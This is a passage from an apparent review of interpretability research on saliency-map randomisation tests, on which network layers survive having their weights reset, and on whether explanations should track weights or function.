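In gradient times input, the outline comes from the input image $x$. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied each pixel of an image by a random number, once using a set of random numbers $u$ and once using another set $v$. The products $x \odot u$ and $x \odot v$, where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, both look like the image. If the background of a digit has the value 0, every background pixel gets a score of 0 whatever the random numbers are, and only the digit's strokes can have other scores. The random numbers affect only the sizes and signs of the scores inside the outline.

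A linear model shows how this applies to particular methods. If $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$ for every input, so random weights produce a gradient map of pure noise. Integrated gradients with baseline $x'$ gives

$$(x - x') \odot \int_0^1 w \, d\alpha = (x - x') \odot w$$

The original paper prints half this value, which must be a mistake, because the scores would then sum to only half the difference between the model's outputs for $x$ and $x'$. With random $w$ and a black baseline, the map is a noisy copy of the image.

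This does not explain why an outline can appear in a map that is not multiplied by the input. For that, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position in the image. Their network applies one 3 × 3 filter $w$, passes each result through a ReLU and adds everything up:

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \text{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

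Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 where it is negative. Away from the border of the image, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

The image affects this formula only through the nine values of $a$ around the pixel. In an area of even brightness, all nine are the same, so every pixel there has the same gradient. At an edge, some ReLUs are on and others are off, so the gradient is different.

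Take a single row of pixels in which a dark stretch of brightness 1 meets a bright stretch of brightness 5. Suppose the filter multiplies a pixel by 3 and subtracts its two neighbours. The result is positive everywhere except at the last dark pixel, where it is $3 - 1 - 5 = -3$. The last row of the table shows what happens when all the filter's weights change sign:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
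| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient, filter (−1, 3, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, filter (1, −3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filters are exact opposites, but both maps mark the boundary between dark and bright. The architecture and the image are enough to produce an outline without any training. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but did not prove, that something similar may happen when many convolutional layers are stacked. Plain gradient maps of deep networks change when the weights are randomised, so the effect cannot be equally strong for all methods.

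Adebayo and colleagues pursued the comparison with edge detectors by erasing everything except the edges from an image. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same as they did for the full image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) goes further and calls these two methods "essentially edge detectors".

But a map that looks like the output of an edge detector can still depend on the trained weights. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) looks for a set of pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output, and the resulting maps can resemble edge drawings. After the weights were fully randomised, the selected regions had almost no overlap with the original ones, with their intersection averaging 4.2% of their union across 100 ImageNet images. A map's appearance is therefore a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a saliency method.

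### Newer methods and networks

Researchers still develop methods that fail the test. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) rewrite a trained network as the difference between two streams that contain no negative weights. One of their methods, SplitLRP, applies LRP to these streams. They tested it on VGG-16 by randomising the last three layers, which combine the convolutional features into logits.

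The SplitLRP maps hardly changed. Across four versions of the method, the rank correlation with signs was between 0.999 and 1.000, and the HOG similarity was above 0.99. For integrated gradients, they were 0.10 and 0.30. Judged by SSIM alone, the SplitLRP maps would seem to have changed slightly more than the integrated gradients maps, since SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56 for SplitLRP and 0.58 for integrated gradients.

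Zimmermann and Loho attribute the result to the absence of negative weights. Nothing cancels out in the two streams, so the numbers grow enormously from layer to layer. As a result, changes to the last layers have little effect on how the relevance is shared among the pixels. This probably also makes the maps uninformative about individual classes. Switching from "boxer" to "tiger cat" only changes which of the last layer's weights the calculation starts from, and those weights have almost no effect on SplitLRP.

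The maps still look good. For one of the four versions, the highest-scoring pixel lay inside the object in 87.1% of images, compared with 79.7% for integrated gradients and 68.0% for the best standard LRP maps. Ranking the methods by this figure would put first the one that takes the least account of how VGG-16 turns features into classes.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) covers more methods and includes a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them. The test used 565 ImageNet images and randomised all the convolutional and linear layers. Each cell below gives the rank correlation without signs, followed by the HOG similarity. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is the transformer.

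| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| LRP, ε rule | 0.34 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.17 / 0.30 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 0.30 / 0.54 | 0.22 / 0.34 | 0.45 / 0.47 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 / 0.87 | constant map | 0.13 / 0.87 |

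The ε rule is the proportional LRP rule with a small constant in the denominator, and the αβ rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. The results match the pattern from 2018 well. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps lose most of their resemblance to the originals, while integrated gradients and LRP maps keep part of it. However, the "full" randomisation did not change the layers that rescale activations or the transformer weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others. Some of the remaining similarity may come from these trained values.

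KernelSHAP is another case where the result depends heavily on the similarity measure. It scores whole patches of similar colour, which a separate program cuts out of the image without using the network. Randomisation therefore doesn't change the patch borders, and the HOG similarity, which compares edges, is 0.87. The patch scores do change, and their rank correlation is close to zero.

*Playing the Network Backward* also examines the calculation that produces a map. It describes the backward pass as a collection of random paths from the logit to the pixels. The map shows only how much weight arrives at each pixel, so two networks could send the weight along quite different paths and still produce similar maps. This is roughly what happened for the αβ rule on the transformer. The paths in the trained and randomised networks had about as little in common as those in two unrelated random networks,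 yet the maps kept a rank correlation of 0.45. The calculation can therefore depend heavily on the trained weights while the map depends on them much less. The paper acknowledges that this does not make such a map adequate for finding faults in a model, because the user sees only the map.

Results outside image classification vary. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) randomised the weights of a network that steers a car. The rank correlation with the original map fell to 0.44 partway through the cascade and then rose to 0.56 at the end, so destroying more of the weights does not always change the map more. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports good results for both integrated gradients and gradient times input on a weather-forecasting model. That test also compared the maps directly with the input data, a sensible way to detect a map that merely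 copies its input.

In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) ran the cascade on networks that classify time series, such as sensor recordings. They compared nine saliency methods on two architectures and six datasets. A network's accuracy falls towards chance as a cascade proceeds, but the maps from LRP, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM often stayed stable. Gradient and integrated gradients maps consistently changed.

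### Passing the test without being faithful

A saliency map that stays the same after the network's predictions have collapsed does not depend on what the network learned, so it cannot be evidence of what the network learned. It may still reflect the architecture, which can capture something about images even without training. Untrained convolutional networks can remove noise from photographs, for example. But a doctor who wants to know why a network made a diagnosis needs information about the trained weights.

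Passing the test establishes much less. A method could add up all the network's weights, use the total to seed a random number generator, and display the resulting noise as a saliency map. Randomising any layer would change the map completely, so the method would pass every version of the test, but its maps would not show which pixels matter. Sarpong and Commey describe the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, and *Playing the Network Backward* notes that gradient maps are not necessarily faithful just because they are sensitive to the weights.

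The time-series experiments show that a method can often fail the randomisation test and still be relatively faithful to the network. Löffler and colleagues also measured faithfulness more directly, by replacing the highest-scoring points of a series with average values and recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Guided Grad-CAM scored above average on this measure although it had often failed the randomisation test, while integrated gradients, which had consistently passed, scored below average. Networks often rely on the most prominent features of their input, so a method that highlights prominent features whatever the weights are will often highlight what the network uses, but its maps would look just as convincing for a network that relied on something else.

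## Which layers can be randomised without loss of accuracy?

Randomising a whole network reduces its accuracy to chance, but randomising a single layer sometimes leaves accuracy almost unchanged. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, investigated when this happens by replacing the weights of trained networks one layer at a time.

### Re-initialisation and re-randomisation

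$\theta_d^0$ denotes the random weights that layer $d$ had before training. Re-initialisation sets layer $d$ back to $\theta_d^0$ and keeps the trained weights in every other layer. Re-randomisation instead gives layer $d$ new random weights $\tilde\theta_d$, drawn from the same distribution as $\theta_d^0$. In both cases, the researchers measured the error on test images without retraining the other layers to compensate. They call a layer robust if replacing its weights reduces accuracy little or not at all, and critical otherwise. They set no threshold for how small the drop in accuracy must be.

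Neither set of random values contains any information from the training data. However, the other layers trained alongside $\theta_d^0$ and have never worked with $\tilde\theta_d$. Take a network with only two weights, which outputs $b \cdot a \cdot x$ and predicts "yes" if the output is positive. Suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever $x$ is positive:

| | $a$ | $b$ | Output | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
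| Before training | −0.1 | 0.5 | $-0.05x$ | all wrong |
| After training | 4 | 0.52 | $2.08x$ | all correct |
| $b$ re-initialised | 4 | 0.5 | $2x$ | all correct |
| $b$ re-randomised | 4 | −0.3 | $-1.2x$ | all wrong |
| $a$ re-initialised | −0.1 | 0.52 | $-0.052x$ | all wrong |

Training fitted $a$ to the random initial value of $b$. The network therefore needs $b$, though not the small change that training made to it. Accuracy that survives re-initialising a layer is thus weaker evidence that the layer is dispensable than accuracy that survives re-randomising it.

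### Fully connected networks

Zhang and colleagues first tested an MNIST digit classifier with three hidden layers of 256 units each. Re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to chance. When they instead re-initialised one layer, returning it to its starting values, the network still classified well unless that layer was the first. A network with five hidden layers behaved the same way.

Their explanation is that these networks are much wider than the task requires. When they increased the number of units per layer, the upper layers became more robust. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, which is harder to classify. They suggest that in a wide network the first layer does the learning, while the layers above it act as random projections, which mix the features they receive in fixed, arbitrary proportions. A wide random mixture usually keeps different inputs distinguishable. During training,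 the first layer can adjust to whatever mixture the upper layers apply, much as $a$ adjusted to $b$. New random values in the upper layers would apply a different mixture, to which the first layer has not adjusted.

Convolutional networks of the VGG type, trained on CIFAR-10, had more critical layers, but these were again mostly near the input.

### Residual networks

Residual networks (ResNets) consist of blocks with skip connections, each of which takes an input $h$ and outputs $h + g(h)$. Many of these blocks were robust to re-randomisation as well as re-initialisation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that $h$ outweighs $g(h)$ in such blocks, so replacing $g$ with a random function changes the sum only slightly. They cite Veit and colleagues (2016), who deleted blocks from trained ResNets without much harm. The final layer, which has no skip connection, was robust to re-initialisation but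 not to re-randomisation.

A ResNet arranges its blocks in stages. At the start of each new stage, the feature maps usually shrink and their number doubles, so the first block cannot simply copy its input forward. Its skip connection has to reshape the input, and these first blocks tend to be more sensitive. The averages below leave out the first block of every stage:

| Network | Images | Error when fully trained | Average error with one block reset |
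|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% |

The 50-layer ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than the 152-layer ResNet-152 on the same images, which fits the idea that robustness comes from spare capacity.

Zhang and colleagues trained these networks without two common aids, which made them less accurate: weight decay, which keeps weights small, and batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of layers. With both, the error of ResNet-152 falls to 4.7% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on ImageNet. Robust and critical layers were still easy to tell apart with these aids. Oddly, resetting many layers of ResNet-50 to their random starting values then harmed accuracy less than resetting them to their values from early in training. The researchers suspect that early training makes large changes that later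 training corrects.

An average over blocks can also hide a single critical part. In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) re-initialised each convolution of a ResNet-18 separately. Re-initialising most of them made little difference to accuracy, but one in the second stage was critical. The pattern was similar when they changed the training algorithm or how they chose the initial weights.

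### The same architecture with different critical layers

Which layers are critical depends partly on how the network was trained. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, compared fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet by different methods. They randomised one layer at a time and measured how much the output probabilities changed, on a scale where 0% means no change. The first convolution and the final layer were critical in every network, and every other layer mattered in at least one. Randomising one convolution in the third stage gave an average score of 36% across the fifty networks, but 95% in a network trained on images blended with other pictures.

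Accuracy gave little indication of how much a network relied on its layers. Across the fifty networks, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the average effect of randomising a layer was −0.46. When the networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images were excluded, it was only −0.17. For a few layers, the effect also varied so much between random draws that the standard error reached 45%.

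### Resetting several layers together

Layers that can each lose their trained weights without harming accuracy generally cannot all lose them at once. Zhang and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network with five hidden layers. Re-initialising any single layer after the first did little harm, but re-initialising all of them together badly damaged accuracy. Resetting two in every three layers was slightly less harmful. When they reset every other layer, the network kept most of its performance.

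ResNets gave similar results on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 stayed fairly accurate when all blocks except the first in each stage were reset, but deeper ResNets did not. Resetting every other block reduced accuracy less. In a separate test, re-randomising one block in every stage of a ResNet with four stages of four blocks each reduced accuracy only from 90.1% to 88.2%.

At least two things could explain why a network tolerates one randomised layer better than several. Two layers may have overlapping functions, so that either can compensate for the loss of the other, as the two thermometers could in the earlier example. Errors may also build up, because a trained layer can partly correct the distorted output of a random layer below it, but a second random layer cannot. This would explain why spreading the random layers out helps.

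Layers can also depend on each other in ways that no test of single layers would detect. For two blocks $i$ and $j$ in sequence, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate the part of $j$'s contribution that exists only because $i$ acted first:

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

For a longer run of layers, the joint part is what remains after subtracting everything that smaller groups of the same layers can explain. In Pythia-410M, a language model with 24 layers, the part that needs six neighbouring layers grew during training from 0.02 to 0.98 times the size of the last layer's contribution. In every model tested, removing such joint parts harmed predictions more than removing a random quantity of equal size. Layers were bypassed rather than randomised, so this is only indirect evidence about resetting layers jointly.

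### How similar are the outputs when accuracy survives?

A network could keep its accuracy after a reset and still make different predictions, if it gained as many correct answers as it lost. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, checked for this. They trained 100 networks on MNIST, each with five hidden layers of 512 units and an output layer, to an average accuracy of 96.8%. They then replaced one layer at a time and compared the outputs with those of the intact network. Re-initialisation gave these averages:

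| Layer re-initialised | Change in accuracy (points) | Images given the same class as before | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −39.9 | 57.4% | 0.46 |
| 2 | −6.3 | 91.7% | 0.27 |
| 3 | −1.9 | 96.2% | 0.29 |
| 4 | −1.4 | 96.8% | 0.31 |
| 5 | −1.7 | 96.3% | 0.33 |
| 6 (output) | −7.0 | 91.0% | 0.38 |

Re-randomising any layer cost about 87 points and left only about 10% of the predictions unchanged, as guessing would.

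Layers 3 to 5 are the best candidates for robust layers, but even there the loss of accuracy is not trivial. Re-initialising layer 4 raises the error from about 3.2% to 4.6%, which is nearly 50% more mistakes. The predicted class changes on 3.2% of the images, more than twice the fall in accuracy. The remaining changes must be on images where the network corrected a mistake, replaced one mistake with another, or made a new mistake that offset a correction.

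Part of this agreement follows from the classifiers' accuracies alone. Two classifiers with accuracies $p$ and $q$ must both be correct, and therefore agree, on at least a share $p + q - 1$ of the images. For layer 4, this minimum is 92.3%. The measured agreement is 96.8%, which is 4.5 percentage points more than the accuracies guarantee.

The last column compares all ten output probabilities, not only the top class. The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical. Suppose a network's probability for the correct digit falls from almost 1 to 0.75, and the remainder is divided equally among the other nine digits. Its predictions and accuracy are unchanged, but the distance is 0.31, the same as for layer 4. So re-initialising a robust layer kept nearly all the predicted classes but noticeably changed the probabilities.

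Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that when accuracy is preserved, the network's "predictive structure" is approximately preserved too. They support this with strong correlations between the change in accuracy and the change in outputs. The change in accuracy accounts for 97.7% of the variation in Jensen–Shannon distance, for example. But the calculation includes the re-randomised networks, whose accuracy and outputs had both collapsed, and a correlation will be high whenever the data contain two such distant groups. Among layers 2 to 5, changing layer 2 reduces accuracy the most but changes the probabilities the least.

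They also tested why re-initialisation does so much less damage than re-randomisation, by giving a layer newly drawn weights but changing each weight's sign to match its initial sign. The network performed better than with fully re-randomised weights. In the two-weight example, this would turn the new value of $b$ from −0.3 into 0.3, and every prediction would be correct again. The result suggests that the trained layers rely partly on the signs of their initial random weights.

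### Larger models

*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2022), the extended version of the original paper, again found that the layers of large networks are either robust or critical. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested several pretrained models, including a vision transformer and three language models. A transformer's layers contain attention weights, which control how the parts of an input exchange information, and an MLP, a small fully connected network that processes each part separately. Each has a skip connection around it. The table gives average accuracy after re-randomising one set of weights in one layer. For the language models, accuracy is the share of next words or word fragments they predict correctly.

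| Model | Intact | Attention, input weights | Attention, output weights | MLP, first weights | MLP, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 79.1% | 77.8% | 77.5% | 52.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-2 | 39.1% | 36.5% | 35.4% | 34.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-2 Large | 43.9% | 43.6% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 42.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.7% | 41.6% | 42.4% | 32.2% | 41.0% |

Unlike the MNIST networks, these models often stay accurate when a layer's weights are replaced with new random values, as the skip-connection explanation predicts. Weights without a skip connection around them are critical here too. Randomising the vision transformer's first or last layer reduced its accuracy to between 0.1% and 0.2%, about the level of guessing among 1,000 classes.

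The averages hide large differences between layers. For the first MLP weights of the vision transformer, mean accuracy was 52.8% with a standard deviation of about 30 points, so some replacements barely affected accuracy while others reduced it severely.

Pythia-1B's developers published its initial weights, so Mason-Williams and colleagues could also reset weights to their initial values. Accuracy was then 42.2% and 42.7% for the two sets of attention weights, and 33.3% and 41.1% for the MLP, only slightly better than with new random values. They describe accuracy as typically preserved, which overstates the result, because even the least damaging of these replacements lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points, about a tenth of the model's correct predictions.

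ResNet34 was more fragile. Randomising the second convolution in a block reduced its accuracy from 73.3% to an average of 36.4%, and randomising the first reduced it to 2.5%. Zhang and colleagues did find robust blocks, but they reset whole blocks, whereas here the rest of the block kept its trained weights and received the output of a random convolution.

For these larger models, there is weaker evidence that outputs are preserved along with accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues report how closely the change in accuracy tracks the change in outputs, but not how similar the outputs were. The change in accuracy accounts for 95% to nearly 100% of the variation in the share of unchanged predictions. Replacements that reduce accuracy more therefore also change more predictions, but this doesn't show how many predictions change when accuracy stays the same. The correlation would be just as high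 if every replacement also changed another 20% of predictions without affecting accuracy.

The accuracies guarantee much less agreement between the original and randomised models here than on MNIST. A vision transformer whose accuracy falls from 79.1% to 77.8% after randomisation must still make the same prediction as the original on at least 56.9% of the images. For Pythia-1B, the guaranteed minimum is zero because both accuracies are below 50%. The true agreement is probably much higher, but we cannot infer it from accuracy.

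### Can the weights show which layers are critical?

The amount that training changes a layer's weights may not show whether the layer is critical. In fully connected MNIST networks, Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between the two. In a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, the relation depended on how the change was measured. The upper layers were robust and their weights had changed little on average, but some individual weights had changed a lot. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, therefore caution that a change in the size of weights may not correspond to a change in performance.

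More elaborate measures do no better at distinguishing critical layers from robust ones. Singular values describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. Chatterji and colleagues found that they looked alike in critical and non-critical layers. Mason-Williams and colleagues examined alpha, a popular statistic that summarises how these values are distributed. Its supporters hold that well-trained layers have an alpha between 2 and 6. In the 100 MNIST networks, all six layers had average alphas between 3.8 and 4.8, although the first was critical and several others were robust. About 17% of untrained random layers also fell between 2 and 6.

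Measures that use data were more informative. Mason-Williams and colleagues ran the test images through each network and counted how often a unit in a replaced layer was active when the original unit was inactive, or the reverse. Accuracy tended to be lower when these mismatches were more frequent, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

Even tests that run the model can give different results about which layers are redundant. In *No Free Swap* (2026), a comparison of internal representations identified layer 7 of a language model as the most redundant, while a test that exchanged layers identified layer 17. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that redundancy depends on the data and the measure of performance as well as on the model.

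This limits what a researcher can infer from trained weights. Suppose a filter in an upper layer responds to fur, and its weights changed considerably during training. The filter's position and values do not show that the network needs it to recognise a boxer. To find out, the researcher has to replace the filter's weights and compare the network's outputs on photographs of boxers before and after, since overall accuracy could stay the same while those predictions changed.

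## If accuracy survives a randomised layer, should the explanation change?

Suppose a researcher replaces one layer of an image classifier with random weights, measures accuracy again, and compares the saliency maps for a photograph of a boxer from before and after. There are four possible results:

| | Map changes | Map stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy falls** | The map depends on the layer's weights, but it may still be wrong about which pixels matter. | The method probably misses something that the predictions depend on, provided the output for this photograph changed too. |
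| **Accuracy holds** | The network may use the photograph differently without losing accuracy, or the method may be unstable. | The network may use the photograph as before, in which case the map is right, or the map may never have depended on the weights. |

Accuracy is an average, so even when it falls, the researcher has to check the prediction for the photograph in question. In the MNIST networks described above, the damaging re-initialisation of the first layer still left more than half of the images in the same class. Some saliency scores should stay the same even if every prediction changes. Binder, Weber and colleagues point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that if the layers below the random one do not respond to a pixel, nothing above them can respond to it. A faithful map should give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation.

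The hardest result to interpret is an unchanged map together with unchanged accuracy. An edge detector would produce the same map for any network. A perfectly faithful method would also produce the same map if the random layer did not affect how the network classifies the photograph. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs to know why accuracy did not change.

### Four ways for accuracy to hold

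The random layer may have no effect on the outputs, for example if the next layer multiplies the random layer's output by zero. The network then computes the same function as before, so a map that describes the function should not change.

Logits can also change without changing which class ranks first. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Before the Flip* after compressing LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The gap between the "yes" and "no" scores shifted, but only 265 of the model's answers to 9,000 yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs changed. Accuracy was 85.9%, compared with 86.1% at 8 bits.

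To judge the size of the shift, Saha and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of each image with an uninformative average. On the 8,277 questions where the replacement had a measurable effect, compression moved the scores an average of 7.6% of the way towards the result without the image at 4 bits and 0.9% at 8 bits. It is less clear that compression makes the model neglect the image, because the shift nearly vanished or reversed when the replacement was a plain grey picture.

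If randomising a layer changes the logits, a faithful saliency map should change as much as the logits' dependence on the pixels does, but this change may be hard to see. For example, if randomisation multiplies every logit by 0.8, all predictions stay the same and every gradient shrinks by a fifth. Software often rescales a map by its largest score before displaying it, which would make the maps from before and after randomisation look identical.

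A shift in the logits changes a prediction only if it exceeds the margin, which is the lead of the top class over the runner-up. Some examples in a large test set have small margins, so moving the logits usually changes a few predictions. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how many predictions changed in 802 altered copies of 19 language models. The alterations included compression, removing layers and adding random noise to the weights. Felicio measured the change in a model's probabilities by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes and ranges from 0, if nothing changes, to 1, if all the probability moves to other options.

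The share of changed top choices was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. If the average total variation is 0.03, about 3% of the top choices will probably change. These were predictions of the next word or word fragment, and the ratio may differ for image classifiers.

Changed predictions leave accuracy as it was if the network gains as many correct answers as it loses. Two models that each classify 90 of 100 images correctly can disagree on 20 of them, if each is wrong about a different ten. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) sets this out by sorting examples into four groups:

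| | Both right | Only the original right | Only the altered model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on different images | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Errors on the same images | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Both rows give both models an accuracy of 90%.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found such exchanges in compressed language models. Six compression schemes changed accuracy on seven benchmarks by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In an experiment closer to randomising a layer, they removed more and more of the last layers of Llama2-13b. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test changed little, while the number of exchanged answers rose almost linearly.

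Gains and losses can roughly balance, even though a wrong answer can change and still be wrong, because wrong answers change more easily. Dutta and colleagues explain that models usually have smaller margins when they are wrong. When they compressed Llama2-70b to 4 bits, 5.0% of its right answers on the multiple-choice test changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. If it had answered 60 of 100 questions correctly before compression, it would lose three right answers and change about five wrong ones. With four options per question, about two of those five would become right.

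A changed prediction does not show how much the map should change. If "boxer" leads "tiger cat" by 0.01, a tiny shift can reverse their order, but the map for the boxer logit should hardly change. A map for the top-ranked class may look completely different, because it now explains "tiger cat".

A network can also start to rely on a redundant feature. Take the two thermometers again, and a model with the score

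$$x_1 + w\,(x_2 - x_1)$$

The bracket is zero for every patient, so any random $w$ gives the same scores and the same accuracy. But the gradient is $(1 - w,\; w)$, so changing $w$ from 0 to 1 switches the model from thermometer 1 to thermometer 2 and changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Here the gradient map should change completely, even though every output on the test data stays the same.

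### What a skip connection preserves

In a residual network, a map can stay nearly the same for a good reason even when the random layer's own branch now computes something else. Each block outputs $h + g(h)$, and randomising a layer inside the block affects only $g$. After its last block, a ResNet applies a ReLU, averages each feature map and multiplies the averages by the final weights, $v_c$ for class $c$. Leaving out the ReLU and the bias, and writing a bar for the average, the logit is

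$$S_c(x) \approx v_c \cdot \overline{g(h(x))} + v_c \cdot \overline{h(x)}$$

The second term does not depend on the random weights. Binder and colleagues write the general case as

$$\hat f(x; \theta_R) = A(x; \theta_R) + B(x)$$

where $\theta_R$ stands for the random weights. If the random layer is further from the output, the split holds only as far as a linear model approximates the layers above it.

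Some saliency methods split in the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues call a method linear if its map for a weighted sum of two functions is the same weighted sum of their maps. Gradients and integrated gradients are linear. If $M_{\hat f}$, $M_A$ and $M_B$ are the maps that such a method produces for the whole model and its two parts,

$$M_{\hat f} = M_A + M_B$$

So part of a faithful map should survive randomisation. A map of absolute values can't be split between the two paths in this way. If a pixel scores 3 on one path and −2 on the other, its total is 1, but the absolute values of the two scores add up to 5.

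Binder and colleagues looked for the surviving part in a ResNet-34, using photographs of a tench (a fish), a golf ball and a church. They randomised one convolution at a time and plotted the 1,000 original logits against the logits after randomisation. The two sets were clearly correlated.

For one of these convolutions, "layer4.2.conv2" in the network's last block, they also computed LRP maps for the correct class. LRP passes relevance backwards step by step, so they could send it through the skip connection only, the weighted path only, or both. Randomisation barely changed the skip-connection map. It changed the weighted-path map a great deal, but that map contributed less, and the combined map looked much as before.

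A randomisation test on this layer would penalise LRP because its map didn't change. But LRP could score better only by adding noise or dropping the skip connection's contribution, and Binder and colleagues point out that either change would make the explanation less faithful.

Their experiment is convincing evidence of where the unchanged part of the map comes from, but weaker evidence that the predictions stayed the same. A thousand logits can be strongly correlated before and after randomisation even if the top class changes, and the plots cover only three images. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that randomising the second convolution of a ResNet34 block halved accuracy on average.

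A model with two pixels shows how the contributions add up:

$$\text{score} = (x_1 - x_2) + 0.1\,(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)$$

The first bracket is the skip connection and the second is the branch with the random weights. At the input (2, 1), replacing the weights has these effects:

| | $w = (1, -1)$ | $w = (-1, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Gradient of the skip connection | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
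| Gradient of the branch | (0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.2) |
| Gradient of the whole model | (1.1, −1.1) | (0.9, −0.8) |

Both signs in the branch's gradient reverse. In the whole model, pixel 1 still raises the score and pixel 2 still lowers it, so the map should look nearly the same. If the model answers "yes" when the score is positive, its answer at (2, 1) stays the same, but it changes for some inputs with small margins, such as (0.95, 1), where the score goes from −0.055 to 0.055.

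Suppose a faulty method returns (1, −1) whatever the weights are. Randomising this branch changes the correct gradient map, rescaled by the largest score, from (1, −1) to (1, −0.89), and few people would see the difference on a screen. The test therefore barely distinguishes the correct method from the faulty one.

A more influential branch does distinguish them. If the factor is 2 instead of 0.1, the same replacement changes the gradient from (3, −3) to (−1, 3), while the faulty method still returns (1, −1). The score at (2, 1) falls from 3 to 1, so the answer is still "yes", although increasing the first pixel now lowers the score and increasing the second raises it.

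### Same function, different weights

Sundararajan and colleagues propose implementation invariance, the rule that networks with the same function should get the same saliency map. They defend it by arguing that a map assigns credit for an output to the inputs, which does not involve the network's internal details. A network often has more weights than it needs, so several weight settings can give the same function. Training may reach any of these settings, depending on where it started, and they consider it undesirable for the map to depend on which one it reaches.

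Adebayo and colleagues hold that a method for debugging a model "ought to be sensitive to model parameters". Their example is the linear model $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, whose gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$. Changing either weight changes both the function and the saliency map, so implementation invariance does not apply.

The two requirements conflict only when the weights change and the function does not. For example, a single hidden unit with the output $v \cdot \text{ReLU}(ux)$ gives $6x$ for positive $x$ and zero otherwise, both when $u = 2$ and $v = 3$ and when $u = 6$ and $v = 1$. Implementation invariance requires the two versions to have the same map, but if maps had to respond to every change in the weights, the two versions would need different maps.

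Adebayo and colleagues need only a weaker rule. They accept that every method ignores some changes, and would reject a method only if it ignores changes that matter for the task. A doctor who wants to know which part of a scan affected a diagnosis loses nothing if both versions of the hidden unit get the same map. An engineer looking for an unusually large weight would need something other than a saliency map. Binder and colleagues agree that changing the weights should change the predictions and thereby the explanation. On this view, a map should respond to the weights to the extent that they affect the function.

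Methods that never use the weights directly can meet this standard. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, studied methods that score a feature by removing it, alone or with others, and recording how the output changes. These methods need only the model's outputs, so they satisfy implementation invariance. On a network that predicts wine quality, their maps still changed during cascading randomisation, and they changed faster than maps from integrated gradients or gradient times input.

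Lin and colleagues also proved a limit on how far such maps can change. For several common methods with $d$ features, and two models $f$ and $f'$ whose maps for input $x$ are $M_f(x)$ and $M_{f'}(x)$,

$$\lVert M_f(x) - M_{f'}(x) \rVert_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}\; \max_z |f(z) - f'(z)|$$

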